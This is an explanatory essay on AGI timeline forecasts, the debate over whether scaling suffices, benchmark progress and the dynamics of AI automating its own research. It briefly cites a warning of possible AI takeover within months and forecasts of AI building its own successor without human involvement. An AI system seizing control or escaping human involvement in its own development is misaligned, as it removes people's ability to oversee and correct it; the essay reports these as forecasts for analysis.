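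Some evidence suggests that skill on one kind of forecasting question does not always carry over to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The test did not include human superforecasters, who may handle conditional questions better.

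Superforecasters seem to revise more readily than experts. When LEAP asked again in 2026 for ratings of AI's technological importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier raised their average by 0.39 points, while experts raised theirs by 0.20. In the first three waves, superforecasters tended to expect less progress than experts where the two groups differed, but by the eighth they expected AGI three years sooner than experts did.

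## The dates side by side

The LEAP panel's medians of 2047 and 2050 are later than most other dates published in 2026, but nearly every forecaster uses a different milestone or condition. The table lists the latest forecast from each group. Where a group published quartiles instead of 10% and 90% dates, the table shows the percentage after the year.

| Forecaster | When asked | Milestone | Condition | 10% | 50% | 90% | Method |
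|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | – | 2027 | – | Model and trends |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AGI at the level of top experts | No substantial deliberate slowdown | – | 35% to 65% before 2028 | – | Model and trends |
| Metaculus users | October 2026 | Weakly general AI | None | September 2026 (25%) | September 2027 | November 2029 (75%) | Crowd forecast |
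| Metaculus users | October 2026 | First general AI, with robotics | None | March 2028 (25%) | November 2030 | October 2036 (75%) | Crowd forecast |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI in every non-physical occupation | AGI before 2100 | – | 2047 | – | Panel |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in every non-physical occupation | AGI before 2100 | 2039 (25%) | 2050 | 2065 (75%) | Panel |
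| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Over 90% of 2025 jobs automatable | None | 2030 (25%) | 2033 | – | Poll |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | No disruption to science | – | 2042 | – | Survey |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | FAOL | None | – | 2098 | – | Survey |

People still quote many older forecasts that newer forecasts or data have superseded. The oldest in the next table comes from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey of AI experts conducted in 2012 and 2013.

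| Forecaster | When asked | Milestone | Condition | 10% | 50% | 90% | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts polled by Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person | No disruption to science | – | 2040–2050 | 2075 | Poll |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | None | 2031 | 2052 | – | Brain-based compute model |
| Davidson | 2021 | AGI | None | – | After 2100 | – | Base rates |
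| AI researchers | 2022 | HLMI | No disruption to science | – | 2060 | – | Survey |
| Davidson | 2023 | AGI | None | – | 2043 | – | Compute model with feedback |
| Epoch AI | 2023 | Transformative AI | None | 2025 | 2029 | 2084 | Scaling law |
| AI researchers | 2023 | HLMI | No disruption to science | 2027 | 2047 | – | Survey |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated coder | Fastest feasible development | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | Model |
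| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated coder | Fastest feasible development | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | Model |

Some widely quoted dates belong in neither table because they don't describe what AI will be able to do. Zvi lists several other things that people mean by "timelines", including the time until AI visibly takes over and the time until humans can no longer change the outcome. For example, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano recently warned of a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months.

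### Dates from people at AI companies

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *WSJ Magazine* in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, or late 2028 to late 2029. According to Free Press Journal (2026), he defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed a test in which an AI trained only on what was known by 1911 must derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. An AI could fail this test even if it matched ordinary people at everything, because almost no human could pass it.

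Hassabis has moved his date later and then earlier. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*, reported that Hassabis thought human-level AI might be only a few years away. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or sooner, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

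Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026 Hassabis's colleague Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. Legg's milestone is "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. His date is earlier than Hassabis's, but his milestone is easier to reach, so the two may not disagree.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2025 that he expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or between January 2027 and January 2028. The World Economic Forum later introduced a Davos conversation between him and Hassabis by describing AGI as "smarter than humans at just about everything". That definition is close to Amodei's milestone and well beyond Legg's.

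Two more dates concern AI research alone. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since a company can announce a target it has only an even chance of meeting.

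### Interests and selection

All these companies gain if investors and customers believe that AGI is close. Hassabis has also admitted, according to Tom's Guide, that he meant some of his language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

A motive of this kind makes a statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the statement false. Suppose an executive would announce AGI within three years 90% of the time if it were really coming, and 60% of the time if it weren't. A listener who started with a 30% chance should then move to 39%:

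(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

If the executive would make the announcement regardless of the truth, the listener should stay at 30%. Lowering the estimate would make sense only if executives were more likely to announce AGI when it was far away.

There are also reasons to think these dates reflect more than salesmanship. In 2001, about nine years before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg was already giving a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Lifland and his colleagues have no AI product to sell and want the industry to pause, yet they give earlier dates than Hassabis. Predicting imminent AGI can also hurt a company by inviting regulation, and Hassabis has argued that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation".

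Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026. Developments they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. If the same factor of one to three applied to longer forecasts, which nobody has tested, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035.

Selection is a bigger problem for the poll of AI safety leaders. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 people who attended a February 2026 summit on existential risk. Half of them gave a median year for AGI between 2031 and 2036, and all of them gave one between 2027 and 2045. People who think AGI is a century away rarely work on preventing AI catastrophes, so few would have been at the summit. One critic added that the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular circle, and had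 given them memos by its central figures to read. An organizer replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. The memos mattered more for the questions about which risks deserve funding than for the one about dates.

Selection makes the agreement among the 59 weak evidence of what other informed people think. Like a commercial interest, it doesn't show that the group is wrong. Some attendees may have chosen this work because good evidence had convinced them that AGI was near, and the survey cannot separate them from people who would have believed it anyway.

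The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of national security leaders, who were selected for different reasons but gave a similar date. The median respondent had a best guess of 2032 for AGI and was 90% confident it would arrive by 2040. The 2040 date looks overconfident, because Lifland's 90% date for the automated coder, an easier milestone, was 2070 as recently as August.

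### What accounts for the spread

Each pair in the next table changes one thing and keeps the rest as similar as the published forecasts allow.

| What differs | Pair | Median years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | LEAP superforecasters on eight-hour software tasks and on AGI | 2028 and 2047 | 19 years |
| Milestone and wording | AI researchers on HLMI and on FAOL, December 2024 | 2042 and 2098 | 56 years |
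| Condition | LEAP experts with and without assuming AGI before 2100 | 2050 and about 2057 | 7 years |
| People | LEAP experts and superforecasters on AGI | 2050 and 2047 | 3 years |
| People | LEAP experts and the public on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 and 2037 | 7 years |
| Date of asking | AI researchers on HLMI, 2022 and 2023 | 2060 and 2047 | 13 years |
| Date of asking | Lifland on the superhuman AI researcher, August and November 2026 | About 2030 and 2027 | 3 years |
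| Method | Filtered model and uplift trend for the superhuman AI researcher, November 2026 | February 2027 and mid-2028 | Over 1 year |
| Method | Davidson's base rates (2021) and compute model (2023) for AGI | After 2100 and 2043 | Over 57 years |

The choice of milestone can also determine whether AGI is still in the future. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an online poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of those polled, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The median answer is therefore around 2029 to 2031, more than a decade before the 2042 that AI researchers gave for HLMI. The poll's small size and later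 date, by nearly two years, may explain part of this gap, but hardly anyone could say that HLMI already exists, since it covers every physical task.

A forecast's conditions matter more for late dates than for medians. The LEAP experts' overall chance of AGI would reach 75% only when their conditional chance reached 94%. If the conditional chance rises steadily from 75% in 2065 to 100% in 2100, it reaches 94% around 2091, 26 years after the published date.

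The choice of people can matter more than the small gaps between LEAP's experts and superforecasters suggest. The safety leaders gave a median of 2033 on a question worded almost like the one on FAOL, while AI researchers had given 2098 for FAOL 14 months earlier. One commenter on the survey credited the narrower range of answers to the change from "all" jobs to 90% of them, and another thought the surveys had asked different people. Both could be right. Several safety leaders said that robots were the bottleneck, and one would have moved the date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, so the last 10% of jobs might add more than a few years. But AI researchers gave 2042 for HLMI, which covers every task, so the last 10% of jobs seem unlikely to explain most of the 65-year gap.

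When a forecast was made matters because reviews often compare forecasts of different ages. In April 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compared the researchers' date of 2047 with dates in the 2030s from markets and compute models. The researchers had answered in October 2023, so some of the gap between methods came from the age of their answers. An individual's forecast can change even faster. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026, and by November he and his colleagues were giving AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

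Davidson's two methods differ so much because the base-rate method is designed to leave out how capable AI already is. Methods that use this evidence tend to give dates closer to each other, even when they measure different things. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project's separate model gave medians of late 2029 and early 2032 for the automated coder. The match depends partly on the revenue threshold, since using $10 trillion instead would move the date to mid-2030.

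### Disagreement about nearly the same event

The AI Futures Project and LEAP define AGI similarly, by comparison with highly skilled professionals. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August update, Kokotajlo estimated a 23% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Three months earlier, the LEAP experts' answers implied a chance of about 20% by 2039. The probabilities are nearly the same, but the dates are 12 years apart. Both forecasts came before METR's study of Anthropic.

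Some of the remaining gap arises because only LEAP's experts had to allow for regulation and for colleagues who are slow to admit that AGI exists. These delays could easily add a few years, but they would explain the whole gap only if panelists expected them to add about a decade.

The medians also make the two sides look further apart than they are. In January 2026, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, Kokotajlo gave 2027 and 2195 as his 10% and 90% dates for superintelligence, and Lifland gave 2028 and 2165. Both ranges include the LEAP medians, so neither forecaster ruled out the panel's dates.

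The forecasts disagree most clearly about how soon AGI will follow once AI becomes very good at software. LEAP's superforecasters put AGI 19 years after reliable eight-hour software work, while Lifland and colleagues think AGI could follow a superhuman AI researcher within months.

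## Whether present methods can reach AGI

Forecasters who expect AGI soon after excellent software AI usually think the same methods will produce both. Many who expect a long wait think those methods lack some essential ability, and that supplying it will take a discovery whose date nobody can predict.

### The case for continued scaling

AI companies can try to improve models by pretraining larger ones on more data, or by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts huge numbers of problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. They can also run models as agents, which work for hours with tools such as a code editor, see the result of each step and try again. People who expect AGI soon argue that these methods are still working, so we should expect them to keep adding abilities until there is some sign that they have stopped doing so.

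In early 2026, a researcher at Redwood Research gave AI agents two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of labor. With an hour or two of written guidance, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor. Mostly because of results like these, the researcher's estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 rose from around 15% to just under 30%.

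The speed at which AI has mastered hard benchmarks also supports this view.

| Benchmark | Task | Best score around launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer the rule that turns one colored grid into another | Under 10% (March 2025) | 77.1% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the aim and rules of an unfamiliar game | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (September 2026) |
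| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a corrected set (September 2026) |

Google reported a score of 77.1% for its Gemini 3.1 Pro. A month later, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the ARC tests, still put language models below 20%.

The ARC-AGI-3 score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra depends on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains that Astra's 99.9% score came from an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize uses the lower figure to compare models from different companies. The best score with the standard harness was 30% as recently as July.

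A score of 62.7% also doesn't mean that Astra failed at 37% of the games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each completed level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 100%. If a good first-time human player needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%, and so would one that matched the baseline in 63% of the games and failed the rest completely.

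The FrontierMath comparison is imperfect too, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all its problems. Tier 4 now has 43 problems instead of 50. Those errors may have caused some of the early failures, but they can't explain most of the rise. QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, reported in September 2026 that Epoch AI considers Tier 4 saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

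### LeCun and the limits of language

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that researchers would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up" large language models (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as still calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

LeCun thinks text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and handling things, and that a machine would need a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) makes a similar case in its chapter on robots and other AI with bodies. Writers rarely state the common sense they share with their readers, so a model can't easily learn it from text. Video doesn't fully solve the problem, because a passive viewer mostly learns which events go together, while an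 agent that acts can test what causes what. But the panel says a body is not strictly necessary for learning causes, and it sees no intrinsic obstacle to human-level robots.

LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate. If a model has a probability e of making a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

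This formula assumes that the model can't undo a mistake. Redwood Research's agents made plenty of bad decisions, but they also wrote tests, noticed failures and fixed them. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a broader study of ordinary office work, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found that making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate only from 60% to about 53%. If a model had an independent 60% chance of getting through each hour, it would complete a ten-hour task 0.6% of the time. However, the models in this study wrote short answers rather than carrying out long chains of actions, so the result is weaker evidence about agents.

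The ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026 are evidence that a system built on a language model can learn how a new environment works by acting in it. They provide little evidence that it could do so in a real kitchen, which is far messier than a simple game. LeCun can also defend his 2025 statement by pointing to the word "just", since companies have added a great deal of reinforcement learning and many tools to their language models. But if the statement allows for such additions, it is a poor reason to expect a long wait, because the companies have found them without abandoning language models.

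### Marcus and reliability

After Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there". AGI Society points out that neither defined the term. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the claim, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. He has long argued that neural networks do well on problems close to their training data and fail unpredictably on others, so people can't trust them with work where mistakes have serious consequences. He wants to combine them with symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules.

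Of the people who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

Mertens and colleagues' data show that the length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the reliability required. By mid-2024, the best models succeeded 60% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. But even in late 2025, they reached 80% success only on tasks that take about five minutes or less. For work that requires 80% reliability, these models would have been much less useful than the longer figure suggests.

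Reliability is easier to achieve if someone can check the answer. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time, its attempts fail independently, and a test always recognizes a correct result. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

Without such a test, the user has five answers and no way to tell which are right. The progress of 2026 therefore weakened Marcus's objection for mathematics and much of programming, where a failed attempt often does no harm beyond the extra computation it uses. The objection remains strong for legal advice or business strategy, where a wrong answer can look as good as a right one.

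### Karpathy and memory

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. One of his main reasons was that language models lack continual learning. A new employee remembers corrections and gradually learns how the company works, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can use what it reads during a task only while that text remains in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that AAAI's panel also listed continual learning and episodic memory, the memory of particular events, among the abilities still missing.

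One reply is that a model can work around its fixed parameters. It can keep notes, search its earlier work and receive summaries of what it has already tried, while the company trains a new version every few months. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores support this, since the same model went from 62.7% to 99.9% when OpenAI's adapter preserved its reasoning and managed its context. Poor memory had limited the model, as Karpathy would expect, but software outside the model was enough to remove that limit.

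A job lasts much longer than a game, though, and a model that can keep its reasoning from one game available may not be able to absorb six months of experience, much of it never written down, and find the relevant part when needed. Redwood Research found that its agents were not very good at using advice, even when a human spotted an obvious mistake. Karpathy's argument is now weaker for projects that last hours or days, but the 2026 benchmarks provide almost no evidence either way about roles that last years.

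### Chollet and generalization

François Chollet, who created the first ARC test in 2019, argues that intelligence should be judged by how efficiently a system learns something new rather than by its skill at a task, because a system can gain skill from enough training data. The ARC tests are therefore meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). ARC-AGI-3 added exploration, planning, memory and the discovery of goals.

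This argument looked strong when models that scored over 90% on many categories of exam questions could barely solve ARC puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concluded that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems were separate challenges, and that poor results in interactive games suggested "fundamental gaps in adaptive exploration capabilities". Less than six months later, Astra had closed most of that gap.

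Low scores when the test launched were always weak evidence that AGI was far off, because the designers chose tasks that existing models failed. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can design such a test, and one saturated test doesn't show that. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

The score also measures only part of what Chollet means by efficiency. It counts the actions a model takes in a new game, but not the computation and practice that went into training it. A model trained on thousands of similar games might play a new one efficiently and still learn an unfamiliar profession much more slowly than a person. Chollet's theory of intelligence could therefore still be correct, even though ARC-AGI-3 no longer provides much evidence that models lack an ability.

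### From benchmark scores to useful work

All three benchmarks have answers or scores that a computer can check. Redwood Research thinks this helps AI because developers can use the scores to train a model, and the model can test its own work during the task. Some tasks offer only the first advantage, because the developer has an answer key and the model does not. Redwood Research estimates that losing the ability to check its own work hurts a model much more than the developer also finding the work hard to grade.

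The same researcher also gave the agents a difficult AI research task. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were bad at choosing which ideas to pursue. Redwood Research thinks that this kind of judgment transfers poorly between fields and improves mainly through pretraining, which advances two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If so, AI could become superhuman at well-specified programming years before it can choose a good research project.

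A related gap appears in the software industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. MIT Sloan described their results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. Programmers may simply be writing more code for each release. But the figures would also fit if coding were only part of the job. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged, output rises by 30% when coding originally took about 36% of the time:

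1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3

The rest of the time might go to deciding what to build, reviewing code and talking to customers. The result shows that a forecaster can't use the amount of code to measure how much of a software company's work AI can do. It doesn't show that AGI is far away, because AI that could also do those other tasks would remove the limit.

Mertens and colleagues tried to measure useful work directly. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of job tasks, and used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. They turned 6,648 tasks into 12,078 specific assignments and had five of 41 models attempt each one. Workers with relevant experience rated the answers from 1 to 9. A 7 meant a manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better.

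Across all the models, 60% of answers were usable without edits, about half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success ranged from 49.8% on legal tasks to 69% on the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Computer and mathematical work was below average at 55.6%, which is surprising given how well AI does on coding benchmarks. One likely reason is that the models could not run or test anything.

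The best models' success rate rose from 60% to a little over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the odds of success grows linearly. The odds rose from 1.5 to about 2.33 in those five quarters, a factor of 1.56. Four more periods like that would multiply them by 5.9, to almost 14 to 1, or a success rate of about 93% in the third quarter of 2030. With their full model, they project 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task, or 78% to 91% for work better than an average worker's. Near-perfect results at the average worker's level would take until about 2035.

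The same progress looks much faster when expressed as time horizons, which double every 2.7 months. Mertens and colleagues prefer success rates because their curve of success against task length is so flat. An improvement that lets a model handle tasks ten times as long with the same success rate in their data would lengthen its horizon only 1.8 times on METR's steeper curve. A fast doubling time can therefore reflect the choice of tasks as much as the speed of progress.

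They regard the projection as a fast scenario, because growth in computing may slow. It might still put the date too late, since the data end in 2025 and exclude agents. On the other hand, each assignment supplied all the information needed and asked for at most 700 words. A real worker has to find the information, deal with other people and notice when the assignment is wrong. A system that succeeds at each of 20 tasks 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. The projection is a reasonable guide to when AI will handle most written assignments, but AGI at the level of top professionals could come much later.

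### What researchers say about a breakthrough

The AAAI report of March 2025 included a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The sample was narrow, although people often cite the result as the view of AI researchers. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were mainly in academia, 19% were in corporate research and about a fifth were students.

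Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with bodies. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% figure comes from roughly 150 to 260 people, who may have had a special interest in the subject. They answered before all the benchmark gains in the table above.

In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% said that AGI already exists. The poll is more recent than AAAI's survey but much smaller, and 44% of its respondents were in Europe. According to Playtech, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% that present methods might be enough and 19.4% that they are enough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence needs a breakthrough. Nothing suggests that the sample was random, and even if it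 were, the margin of error on the 52.4% would be nearly ten percentage points in either direction.

The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. The percentages imply that 23 people thought AGI already existed, while only 20 thought present methods were enough to build it. At least three people therefore thought AGI already existed without being sure that present methods could produce it.

The two surveys asked different questions of different people, and AAAI's sample was mostly North American, so the figures of 76% and 52% don't show that doubt about present methods fell. Someone could also think that scaling alone will fail without thinking that whatever else is needed counts as a breakthrough.

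People who think AGI needs a breakthrough can still expect it soon. In the Cybernews poll of 103 people, 54 thought a breakthrough was needed and 68 thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 19 must have held both views.

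## Whether progress will speed up or slow down

AI may be about to do much of the research needed for a breakthrough, which is one reason to expect one soon. But even if present methods are enough to build AGI, it could take a long time if companies first run short of money, chips or electricity. Both arguments depend on how fast AI improves over the next decade.

### When research speeds itself up

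Suppose AI can do all the work of AI researchers, and a company runs as many copies as its chips allow. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, which find further improvements. But improvements tend to get harder to find. Economists describe the balance between these two effects with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but the workforce has also doubled, so it takes 71% as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research, so the doubled workforce needs twice as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

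| r | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |

Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Even if progress eventually slows, it could be rapid at first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, once AI is as good as an expert and costs no more to run than it does now.

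They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but in two of the three the 90% range extends below 1. Using the averages, they find that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and what takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks.

That calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries 2.6 times as frequent. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that in the standard economic model the rate at most doubles, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If it exactly doubles and r stays the same, each doubling takes 82% as long as the one before, and the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months. The estimates of r may also be too high, since they come from years when computing power grew rapidly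 and may have caused some of the gains. But most of them leave out improvements made after pre-training, which could make them too low.

With r at 2, the times in the table shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. Ord shows that this requires the time each loop takes to shrink toward zero as well. A large training run now takes three months or more, which would allow at most about four generations a year, however good each one was. This is a serious objection to forecasts of unlimited growth within days or months, but it matters less for the date of AGI, which may be only a few generations away.

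### What could weaken the loop

Researchers need computation to test their ideas. Suppose researchers and computation for experiments matter equally, so that doubling the number of researchers without adding chips multiplies research effort by only 1.41. Then even if r is 2, the next doubling takes as long as the last one. If r is 1.5, it takes 12% longer, so progress slows.

Better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, which would help if small experiments could show what works in large models. But if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, Chan and colleagues think the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone. Nobody outside the companies knows which is true. Experiments already use a lot of computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that they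 took 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024, while final training runs took 10%.

AI may also improve some parts of the process much more than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham et al., 2026) predicts that agents will do well where they can test ideas easily, such as prompting, and worse at pre-training, where it takes a long time to learn whether a change works at scale. If two parts of the process each use half the computation and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total computation needed falls to 55% of its original level, which makes the whole process about 1.8 times as efficient. Making that part infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI starts to improve the other part too.

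They also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. If only the narrow ones sped up, AGI could come long after automated AI research, a possibility that Tadepalli also raised. Marcus made a similar point in June 2026 in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, writing that Anthropic had shown faster coding under human control and that AGI would still need new ideas.

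### The evidence from 2026

Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The company's own models made the ratings, and Anthropic had reason to want an impressive figure because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The figure also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

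Estimates of Anthropic's actual pace rose during the autumn. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the company's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, which did not establish a doubling. The documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7, and METR's November study gave 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), partly because the study included models Anthropic had not released. Zvi adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed.

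Earlier in the year, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos's abilities might come from an unusually large increase in training computation, which Anthropic could not keep repeating. METR now says it is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. But METR also warned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

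Anthropic invited METR in, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's redactions mean that outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

In May, METR wrote that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. It was similarly skeptical of informal polls in which, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

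AI can double the pace of research without starting a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computation if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from models about 16 points better than those of early 2025, which is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

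This result depends heavily on the productivity figure. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is probably too high, and cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those gains would mean only 2% to 4% per index point, so the loop would need to be roughly four to seven times stronger to reach the threshold. But the gain per point seems to be rising. The gain reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, a period in which the index normally rises by about nine points. If employees exaggerated equally in both surveys, that would be about 14% per point, just under the threshold. Two members of the team, writing for METR, call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

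In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. His reasons, summarized in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, include diminishing returns and OpenAI data showing that AI can automate only short pieces of research. He also said that progress had not yet sped up. METR's later study weakens only this last argument. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found diminishing returns, with each unit of AI progress costing more than the one before. Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, arguing that AI research resembles mathematics, where persistence and many easy discoveries recently took AI from useless to excellent.

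Chan and colleagues conclude that AI's contribution is below the threshold but probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers are trying to automate research, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The group also asks governments to make AI companies report how far they have automated their research, a request that people trying to promote those companies would have little obvious reason to make.

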